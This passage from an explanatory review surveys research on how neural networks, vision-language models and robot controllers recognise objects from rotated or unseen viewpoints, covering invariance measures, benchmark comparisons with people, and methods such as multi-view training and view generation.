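The first measure, A, is high when a small turn is enough to reach the test orientation from a training orientation:

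A = max (1 − φ/180°).

The second, E, is high when the axis of the turn is close to the camera's line of sight, v, so that the turn is nearly an in-plane rotation:

E = max |v · e|.

Here v and e are arrows of length 1, and v · e is the cosine of the angle between them. In both formulas, "max" means the highest value across all training orientations. The table shows how the two measures differ with only one training orientation.

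| Turn from the training orientation | A | E |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of 10° | 0.94 | 0 |
| Pitch of 90° | 0.50 | 0 |
| Roll of 90° | 0.50 | 1 |
| Pitch of 10°, then roll of 90° | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The pitch and the roll are both 90 degrees, so A doesn't distinguish them, but E does. The last row shows a view that differs from a rolled training view by only a small rotation in depth.

The third kind of change concerns the silhouette. A distant airplane's outline from below is the mirror image of its outline from above. The researchers therefore gave every training orientation a half turn that produces the matching outline, then recalculated A and E from these new orientations to get S_A and S_E.

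Accuracy does not rise in proportion to these measures, so the formula passes each through an S-shaped curve,

σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(b(a − x^c))),

and adds the results:

f = σ(A) + σ(E) + σ(S_A) + σ(S_E).

Each of the four terms has its own values of a, b and c, which set the position and steepness of its curve.

With 40 fully seen objects, the correlation between f and the measured accuracy was above 0.8 in every experiment (1 would be a perfect match). Cooper and colleagues chose the twelve constants to maximize this correlation, so it measures how well the formula fits accuracies that were already known, which is easier than predicting them in advance. Still, twelve constants are few for a whole map of orientations, and a simpler predictor that recorded only whether an orientation was in the training band had a very low correlation.

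As the number of fully seen objects rose, E alone predicted accuracy better and A predicted it worse. The extra objects therefore helped mainly with in-plane rotations of views in the training band. Even with few fully seen objects, a network could handle small rotations, presumably because they hardly change the image.

The silhouette terms made little difference overall. They helped most when the partially seen airplanes had appeared only from the front, and the network could then recognise them from behind. This is the closest any of these networks came to recognising an unseen side, but an airplane's outline from behind is the mirror image of its outline from the front, so the training pictures already contained it. Monkeys in the wire experiments similarly recognised wires, but not solid objects, at 180 degrees.

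Accuracy on partially seen objects was at or below chance in the remaining orientations, where the formula predicts failure. Pretraining on ImageNet made no meaningful difference. Randomly rotating all the training pictures in the plane gave high accuracy in the orientations that the formula predicts the network can handle, but accuracy in the others stayed at or below chance.

The experiment's design may be partly responsible for the scores below chance. In training, every picture from outside the band showed a fully seen object. A network could therefore learn to associate orientations outside the band with those objects, much as Kayhan and van Gemert's network learned to use height in the picture as a clue to the order of two blocks. If so, the scores may understate what the networks learned about the partially seen objects.

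### Why the paperclip networks failed at roll

These results seem to conflict with the paperclip study by Siddiqui and colleagues, in which networks trained on wires turning about the vertical axis failed when the wires rotated in the image plane. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, networks learned to handle in-plane rotation best.

The likely reason is that none of the paperclips appeared rolled in training, whereas 10 to 40 of the objects in the later experiment appeared at every angle of roll. A network could therefore learn from those airplanes how roll rotates an image and apply this to the rest.

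This explanation is an inference, since Cooper and colleagues do not discuss the paperclip study. It fits the finding that both sets of networks recognized rolled objects better when their training pictures included more of them. A direct test would be to show a network some paperclips at every angle of roll and then test it on rolled images of the others.

It is less clear why the networks did not learn to handle rotations in depth from the same fully seen objects. Cooper and colleagues speculate that self-occlusion prevents this. That can't be the only reason, because paperclips barely occlude themselves and networks also failed to recognize them when they were rotated about new axes. Another likely reason is that how a rotation in depth changes an airplane's image depends on that airplane's three-dimensional shape, so training on other airplanes helps only to the extent that their shapes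 are similar.

The chair-drawing network described earlier did achieve some transfer of this kind. Forty airplanes may be too few to learn how airplanes in general change in appearance as they turn. The airplane task was also harder in one respect, because a rough picture of a chair can look right without being accurate enough to tell that chair from 49 similar ones.

### The shared-feature hypothesis

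Cooper and colleagues propose that transfer happens through features that objects share. For example, a unit may learn from the fully seen airplanes to respond to an engine under a wing at every angle of roll. It will then respond at every angle to a similar engine on a partially seen airplane, even though the network has seen that airplane at only a few angles.

To look for such units, they examined the layer just before the network's answer. For each unit and each object, they compared the average response in the training band, s, with the average response in the orientations that the formula marks as manageable, g:

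invariance = 1 − |g − s|/(g + s).

Average responses of 0.6 and 0.4 give an invariance of 0.8, while 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.5. A unit that hardly responds to an object would also appear invariant, so they counted only units with strong responses in both sets of orientations. They then repeated this for the orientations marked as unmanageable.

For partially seen objects, invariance was higher in the manageable orientations and rose with accuracy. It also closely matched the invariance for fully seen objects in the same network, usually to within about 0.1, as one would expect if the network used the same units for both groups.

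The measurements establish these correlations. As Cooper and colleagues say, it is a hypothesis that the invariance spreads from fully seen to partially seen objects through shared features, and that it causes the better recognition. A stronger test would be to switch off the units in question and see whether the network can no longer recognise the partially seen objects outside their band.

Accuracy outside the band also rose when the fully seen objects were airplanes and the partially seen ones were the angular figures, or the other way round. These two groups have no wings or engines in common, so the network must have relied on more general features, perhaps edges and corners. The result also fits the idea that the network mainly learned how images rotate.

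A network can recognise an object from many sides without invariant units. The networks recognised fully seen objects almost perfectly in every orientation, including those where invariance was low. They could use different units for different views, as Poggio and Edelman's network did with its stored views. But that requires training pictures of the object from each side, which the networks did not have for the partially seen objects.

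### Changing the training instead of the pictures

If invariant units help, a designer could try to produce more of them from the same pictures. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other changes to training in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*. They used ResNet-18 and grids like those of Madan and colleagues, with digits in different places, toy vehicles and computer-drawn cars at different angles, and household goods under different lighting. With ordinary training on few combinations, accuracy was far lower on withheld combinations than on familiar ones.

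The change aimed at invariance adds a penalty to the network's training error. The software takes two pictures, x and x', from the same category and measures the distance between a late layer's responses to them, g(x) and g(x'):

penalty = λ ‖g(x) − g(x')‖,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. A network that responds very differently to the front and side of the same car has a larger error, so training pushes the two responses together.

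Sakai and colleagues also trained for 1,000 passes through the pictures instead of 100. Accuracy on familiar combinations had levelled off by then, but accuracy on withheld ones often kept rising. Finally, they adjusted batch normalisation, a step that rescales the responses inside a network using a running average. They made the average follow recent pictures more closely than it does under the software's default setting.

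Each change was tested in 12 comparisons, covering four collections at three levels of diversity. The penalty raised average accuracy on withheld combinations in 11 of them, and the other two changes each did so in 9. The largest gain, 22.2 percentage points, came from longer training. Using all three changes together was worse than using none in 7 of the 12 comparisons.

Sakai and colleagues also scored units for selectivity and invariance, and found that these scores had a correlation of 0.891 with accuracy on withheld combinations. When a change to training raised the scores, accuracy rose in 23 of 26 cases. Accuracy also rose in 6 of 10 cases where the scores did not, so something besides these units can improve recognition.

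The gains may be hard to repeat in practice. The researchers chose the settings for each method, including the ordinary one, by testing them on withheld combinations in a separate trial. A designer who has no pictures of the missing views can't do that. The penalty also compares only pictures in the training set. If the set shows the front and side of a car, the penalty can make the network respond alike to both, but it can't train the network's response to the back if no picture shows it.

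### What other mugs say about the back of a new one

A network can learn from other objects what the members of a category have in common. When Madan and colleagues tested their networks on four car models left out of training, the networks trained on more combinations judged the viewing angle better. Cars look enough alike from the side for this to work with an unfamiliar model. Similarly, training on other mugs can help a network recognise the back of a new one as a mug.

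Identifying the individual mug is harder, and the difficulty depends on what its back has in common with its front. Some properties, such as the colour of the rim, are visible from both sides. A network trained on other mugs can learn to rely on these and to ignore properties that change with the angle.

Sometimes an object's front gives only a statistical clue to its back. Suppose a network has learned 40 mugs from every side, 20 with a slogan on the front and 20 without. Nine of the mugs with slogans also have a logo on the back, but only one of the mugs without slogans does. The network then learns two new mugs from the front alone, A with a slogan and B without, and has to identify which one appears in a picture of a back with a logo. If both mugs were equally likely to be in the picture, A is the better answer, with a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent.

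A network can also recognize an unseen side by elimination if the set of objects is closed. If it has learned that B's back is plain, a back with a logo must belong to A. The largest training set in the Biased-Cars experiment allowed this in principle, because it included pictures of every model except the withheld one at each angle. The results don't show whether the networks used elimination.

If logos are just as common on mugs with slogans as on mugs without, and the backs of both new mugs are missing from training, the picture is equally likely to show A or B. Training on 40,000 other mugs instead of 40 would give a more precise estimate of how common logos are, but the chance of naming the right mug would still be 50 per cent.

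## Large pretrained models and methods that supply the missing views, 2022 to 2026

A network trained on forty airplanes shown from every side learned little about how other airplanes look when rotated in depth. The largest vision models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, which show far more kinds of object from far more sides. Researchers call these models pretrained because they go through one long round of training before being used for many tasks, sometimes after fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task. The best of them recognise objects in unusual poses far better than networks trained on ImageNet alone, though most still lose accuracy.

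### Thirty-eight networks and seventeen objects

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny compared 38 networks whose training sets ranged from 1 million to 3.6 billion pictures. They tested the networks on 17 computer-drawn objects, such as a tank, a park bench and a jeep, which they turned about one axis at a time in front of different backgrounds. They chose objects that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised more than 90 per cent of the time within 10 degrees of upright. After larger turns, accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points depending on the network.

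The amount of training data mattered, while architecture and type of training made little difference. The smallest drop, 14.5 points, came from Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million pictures. SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat it, possibly because Noisy Student's training included rotated and sheared copies of its pictures, while SWAG's developers only cropped and flipped theirs. Network size also mattered, since a smaller EfficientNet trained on the same 300 million pictures did no better than many networks trained on less data.

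Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned 90 degrees in depth. Noisy Student labeled a tank at 90 degrees as a shield, and a cannon as a harp or a guillotine. Accuracy recovered beyond 90 degrees, perhaps because a long object turned by 90 degrees may point straight at the camera, while at 180 degrees its outline is often a mirror image of the familiar one. Some mistakes were reasonable. When a hammerhead shark's head was out of sight, the network labeled it as another kind of shark, as a person probably would.

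The networks did worse when changes were combined. Turning an object about all three axes instead of one lowered each network's accuracy by another 6 to 16.5 percentage points. When the researchers also changed the object's size, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points below the score for upright objects. Multiplying the accuracy for rotation alone by the accuracy for size alone predicted most of these results. For example, a network that is right 80 per cent of the time after a rotation and 70 per cent after a change of size should be right 56 per cent of the time after both.

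Accuracy fell less on photographs of real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy on these frames was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. But people rarely film an object such as a bench from underneath, so this test contains fewer unusual views.

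### People with 40 milliseconds to look

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and networks the same test. They rendered each of 51 objects upright and in 180 random orientations, then selected 147 pictures. Each picture came with two possible names, so guessing would be right half the time.

Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150. A flickering checkerboard followed immediately to interrupt further processing of the image. Everyone then repeated the test with no time limit and took about two seconds per picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last seven rows are vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. Most of them can answer written questions about a picture, while SigLIP only scores how well a caption fits.

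| Who or what answered | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Average of five vision networks | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
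| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

Given enough time, people scored just as well when the objects were rotated, while the five vision networks' scores fell by more than 30 points. The two Gemini models came close to people's untimed score. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, which was possible because answers outside the two options counted as wrong.

The way the researchers chose the pictures exaggerated the gap between the networks and people, but it does not account for the whole gap. About half the rotated pictures were ones that Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified, and the wrong answer offered for each was the label EfficientNet had given it. The five vision networks averaged 54.2 per cent on these pictures. On rotated pictures that EfficientNet had classified correctly, they averaged 80.0 per cent, while people were almost perfect.

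People who had only 40 milliseconds scored about as well as the vision networks, but they made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues compared errors with a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two observers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 49 per cent of the pictures and both wrong on 9 per cent, so they should agree on 58 per cent. If they actually agree on 79 per cent, κ is 0.5. Networks agreed with one another significantly more than they agreed with people. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it. People who had little time had trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline is much like a lampshade's, but the networks recognised it, possibly from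 the pattern on its surface.

Ollikka and colleagues suggest several ways the brain might use the extra time, such as gathering more evidence or passing signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones. Eye movements and exchanges with other parts of the brain probably take too long to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The vision networks in the test do a fixed amount of processing, so they cannot use extra time. Ullman's alignment theory would also allow for slower responses without extra errors, but people in this test chose between names of familiar kinds of object, so they may not have needed to rotate anything in their heads.

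### Fifteen degrees at a time

Ollikka and colleagues used random orientations, so their scores do not show how accuracy changes with distance from a known view. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) measured this for seven pretrained models, without further training, in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*. They sorted pictures of objects in 15 categories, including sofas, sinks and toy cows, into seven groups by camera angle, from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of 15.

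Their program stores the model's features for every small patch of the reference pictures, with a label for what the patch shows. For each patch of a picture from a new angle, it finds the 30 most similar stored patches and combines their labels. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a category, divided by the area they cover together. If the program marks 100 pixels as sofa, the sofa covers 100 pixels, and 80 pixels are in both, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

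| Model | References at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° | References at 0° and 90° | Reference at 0° only | Loss from first column to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.790 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.734 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.748 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.530 | 0.481 | 15% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.592 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.462 | 31% |

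The last column mixes the effect of extrapolation with that of distance, because a test view is 15 degrees from the nearest reference in the first condition and up to 90 degrees away in the third. Still, DINO does better than DINOv2 when there are reference views every 30 degrees, equally well when the only references are at 0 and 90 degrees, and worse when there is just one, so a model that interpolates well between closely spaced views doesn't necessarily extrapolate well.

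None of the models collapsed at a particular angle. Scores fell fastest over the first few steps and then levelled off, and only TIPS lost more than a tenth of its original score in a single step. The paperclip networks failed much more abruptly, but they had to tell thousands of similar wires apart, whereas this program only has to distinguish objects as different as a sofa and a sink. The test is also a mild one for unseen sides, because no picture was taken from behind the starting view.

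### Vision-language models and rotation in 2026

Several studies in 2026 tested newer vision-language models, mostly on questions about rotation itself. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees. The questions concerned yaw, and both pictures in a pair showed the same product. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the 12 models and for people.

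| Question | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Was the turn below, equal to or above 90°? | 40.3 | 37.0 | 93.3 |
| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1 | 40.7 | 88.9 |
| Which exact angle was it? (multiple choice) | 34.6 | 24.7 | 56.5 |
| Which picture shows the named side? | 75.9 | 65.3 | 100 |
| Which picture shows the object after a stated turn? | 37.5 | 32.8 | 87.2 |

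Guessing would score 33.3 per cent on the second and third questions and 11.1 per cent on the fourth. The models noticed a turn almost every time but judged its size poorly. When asked for an exact angle, three models that the researchers examined closely chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees in at least 91.8 per cent of cases. They did the same when given no picture, so the preference must come largely from text.

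The models' internal features contained some of the information, since a linear formula fitted to them classified turns as small, medium or large more accurately than the models' own answers did. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small decoder to extract the approximate rotation from the features and gave its output back to the model as text. This raised the average score across all eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points in three models. The method helps a model report an angle, which is a different task from recognising an object from that angle.

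The last question in the table is closest to the problem of unseen views, because it requires predicting how an object will look after a turn. GPT-5.4 scored 50 points below people on this question. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports a similar weakness with pictures turned upside down, which involves no depth. Models could recognise the turned picture when given it, but failed to predict from the original what the turned picture would show.

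Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, also tested rotation within the picture plane. They gave models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. When it could, GPT-5.2 correctly answered yes for 99 per cent of photographs, 85 per cent of sketches and 70 per cent of handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 85, 73 and 55 per cent. Qwen3-VL-8B almost always answered no.

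Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar content rather than geometry. The drop in accuracy from photographs to sketches supports this, but GPT-5.2 recognised only 53 per cent of rotated letters in Times New Roman, which must be among the most familiar shapes in its training data. The wording of the question also matters. Models did better when asked whether two pictures contained the same object, so a wrong answer about rotation is weak evidence that a model can't recognise the object.

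### Does scale bring extrapolation or coverage?

A larger training set can improve recognition of unusual views in two ways. It might teach the model something general about how the appearance of objects changes as they turn, which would let it extrapolate to sides of an object that are missing from the training data. Or it might simply contain the unusual views.

If one photograph in 1,000 shows an object from an unusual side, ImageNet's roughly 1,300 photographs of a category would include one or two such views. Noisy Student's training set was roughly 230 times larger than ImageNet, and a category with 230 times as many photographs would include about 300. A model trained on 300 photographs of the undersides of buses would only need to interpolate to recognize another underside.

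The evidence on Noisy Student fits this explanation. It was especially tolerant when Abbas and Deny rotated whole pictures, backgrounds included, and its training had included pictures rotated in the same way. It was less tolerant of rotation in depth, which augmentation had not supplied. Cooper and colleagues controlled exactly which views their networks trained on, and they also found little transfer to rotations in depth that showed new surfaces.

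Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Google has not released the pictures it used to train Gemini, so nobody outside the company can count how many showed violins end-on or chairs upside down. The test objects came from Sketchfab, a public website for 3D models, and pictures of some of them may have been in the training data. Gemini might also have learned, from millions of objects, a general rule that it could not have learned from forty. Ollikka and colleagues' test can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither can any other test that uses familiar kinds of object and a model with undisclosed training data.

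A better test would use asymmetric objects designed after the model's training ended. The model would get pictures of one side of each object and then have to distinguish similar objects seen from other angles. Even then, success would show extrapolation only where the given pictures, or knowledge of other objects, could predict something in the new views.

### Collecting, rendering and searching for views

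The most reliable remedy is to add pictures of the missing sides to the training data. When Alcorn and colleagues did this, recognition improved greatly for the objects in those pictures but little for others in the same categories. Extra views are also harder to produce than most other augmented images. A program can blur or crop any photograph, but it needs an object's three-dimensional shape to turn the object.

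Some methods use that shape to choose the views that a network finds most difficult. If L(v) is the network's error on a picture from viewpoint v, ordinary training reduces the average of L over the available pictures, while adversarial training tries to reduce

max L(v),

the error at the worst viewpoint. A program searches for that viewpoint, renders the object from it and adds the picture to the next round of training. It then searches again, because a new viewpoint may now be the worst. Suppose a network's errors on the front, side and underside of a bus are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. If 98 per cent of the training pictures show the front and 1 per cent show each of the others, the average is only 0.13, so ordinary training has little reason to improve on the underside. The worst case is 3.0, and the search concentrates on it.

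ViewFool, a search method from 2022, works on real objects by first reconstructing them in three dimensions from photographs. According to Lilova and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues found that convolutional networks and vision transformers are still sensitive to viewpoint changes, and that adversarial training made them more tolerant of these changes than ordinary rotation of the training images did.

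The search can only find weaknesses that its three-dimensional model can show. For example, a reconstruction made from photographs of the front of a bus can't reliably show the underside. Madan and colleagues' search also found errors close to most correctly classified pictures, even after training that covered every direction. This suggests that correcting the worst viewpoint for one object may leave many other viewpoints nearly as bad.

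### Making features agree across views

Most pretrained models process each picture separately, so the same corner of a table can produce different features in two photographs. Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025), in *Multi-View Foundation Models*, let a transformer compare several pictures of a scene by adding a new layer after each original layer. Each new layer combines information from every patch of every picture. The new layers initially have no effect, so the model starts with its original behavior and changes gradually during training. One version also receives the camera's position and direction for each picture.

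The training data consists of photographs of indoor scenes with known corresponding points. Segre and colleagues train the model to match these points across pictures. The model compares a point in one picture with every position in another, converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the positions as its estimate. If the true match is at column 5 and the model puts a weight of 0.7 on column 5 and 0.3 on column 9, its estimate is column 6.2. The penalty is the distance from the true match, here 1.2 columns. To keep the penalty low, the model needs features that agree across views but differ between places. Penalising only the differences between the features of corresponding points would fail, because a model could reduce that penalty to zero by giving every point the same features.

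Segre and colleagues report significantly better matching of points between views, but somewhat worse recognition. Their version of a small DINOv2 model classified 58.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for the original. Three earlier methods with the same aim lowered accuracy to between 48.7 and 56.3 per cent.

This approach can help a system recognize that two photographs show the same mug if they share some visible surface. It can't match the front with the back, because training provides matches only for points that appear in both pictures. A model given a single photograph also has no other view to compare it with.

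### Building rotation into the network

Convolution makes a network respond predictably to shifts, and designers can make it respond predictably to roll too. For instance, the network can apply each filter at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and keep the strongest response. If it then pools over all positions, quarter turns of the picture don't change the output for any object, even without rotated training images. Finer steps cover more angles but need more computation. Complete tolerance of roll can also be a disadvantage, because the network could not tell a 6 from a 9.

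Pitch and yaw do not rearrange the pixels in any fixed way, so designers can't build in tolerance of them like this unless the input includes depth. The two points on the wire object described at the start, at depths 0 and 2, stay 2 units apart in space however the wire turns, but the distance between them in the image grows from 0 to 1 when it turns 30 degrees. A network that works with distances in space therefore gets the same numbers before and after the turn.

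A depth camera can provide these measurements, but only for the surfaces in front of it. Its scan of the front of a mug contains no points from the back, so even a network with perfect rotation symmetry would still treat scans of the two sides as different shapes. Built-in symmetry can handle the change in projection but not self-occlusion.

### Drawing the hidden side

If no photograph shows one side of an object, a program can generate an estimate of it. Zero-1-to-3, released in 2023, takes one picture of an object and a requested camera movement, and produces a picture from the new position. It further trains a model that generates images from text, using pairs of rendered views of many 3D objects. Later systems generate several views together so that the views are consistent. Designers can add the generated pictures to a recogniser's training set.

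Like the linear object classes of Poggio and Vetter, these programs use information about how other objects look from both sides, but they learn it from far more examples. The back of a generated chair will usually have legs in sensible places. This may be enough for category recognition, which only requires typical views of chairs from behind.

For instance recognition, the picture is a guess. Suppose a quarter of all mugs have a logo on the back and nothing on the front indicates which ones do. A generator that reproduces this frequency draws a logo a quarter of the time, regardless of the real mug. It is right about whether there is a logo with probability

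0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625,

which is worse than the 0.75 achieved by always drawing a plain back. When it does draw a logo on a mug that has one, the design will almost certainly be different. A recogniser trained on that picture would learn the invented logo as a feature of the mug. Generating many backs instead of one would at least reveal how uncertain the guess is, because some would have logos and others would not.

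### Robots with a moved camera

Robot control makes it easy to measure how much poor viewpoint coverage hurts performance, because a robot whose camera has moved either completes its task or doesn't. Unlike an object recognition system, a robot must choose movements, but moving the camera changes the image with the same geometry in both cases.

In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained systems to control simulated bodies and robot arms from camera pictures. During training, they slightly shifted some pictures and blended unrelated images into others, and VIGOR learned to make the same predictions despite these changes. In tests with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, it scored 3.4 per cent higher than the next-best method on one set of tasks and 43.6 per cent higher on another.

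The researchers then rotated the camera, which they had never done in training. It could turn up to 27 degrees in each direction in the easy condition and up to 72 degrees in the hard one. Every method, including VIGOR, performed much worse, and none kept reliable control. The test also changed the camera's distance, and the body being controlled sometimes left the picture, so rotation alone may not account for the whole drop. Still, learning to ignore colours and backgrounds did not prepare the systems for a change in viewpoint.

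Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *G³VLA*, did include different viewpoints in training. They started with π0, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. They rendered each of 500 simulated task demonstrations from one of 16 camera viewpoints, so using more viewpoints did not add demonstrations. They tested the model on those viewpoints and on eight others.

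The ordinary model completed 86.1 per cent of tasks from the training viewpoints and 80.6 per cent from the new ones. G³VLA adds information about the camera. It calculates the direction from the camera to what each patch of the picture shows. With a focal length of 200 pixels, for example, a patch 100 pixels to the right of the centre lies about 27 degrees to the right. It also uses the cameras' positions to relate patches in different pictures. With these additions, the scores rose to 89.1 and 87.0 per cent. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed from each new viewpoint.

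| New camera viewpoint | π0 | G³VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Far to the left | 78.4 | 89.4 |
| Far to the right | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| High | 88.5 | 93.7 |
| Low | 75.2 | 81.9 |
| Close | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| Distant | 80.3 | 91.4 |
| Right, high and close | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| Left, low and distant | 68.3 | 78.3 |

The ordinary model lost only 5.5 points on average at viewpoints outside its training set, so varied training views may explain much of its robustness. A second camera on the robot's wrist also helped, because it moved with the arm and was unaffected by the change of viewpoint. Both models did worst when the direction, height and distance were all new. Combined changes were also hardest for the networks that Abbas and Deny tested.

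G³VLA's advantage depends on information about where the cameras are. In a standard test without new viewpoints, it completed 87.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 84.6 for the ordinary model. Small errors in the camera measurements lowered its score by 0.4 points, but random measurements lowered it to 79.2.

Tests on real robots gave mixed results. Peng and colleagues trained the models on ten viewpoints and tested them on three others, with four attempts at each. In the final version of the π0 model, the extra camera information raised the score from 75.0 to 87.5 per cent for stacking containers and pouring nuts, but left it at 58.3 per cent for moving a test tube. With the newer base model π0.5, the test-tube score rose from 41.7 to 58.3 per cent, a difference of two attempts out of twelve.
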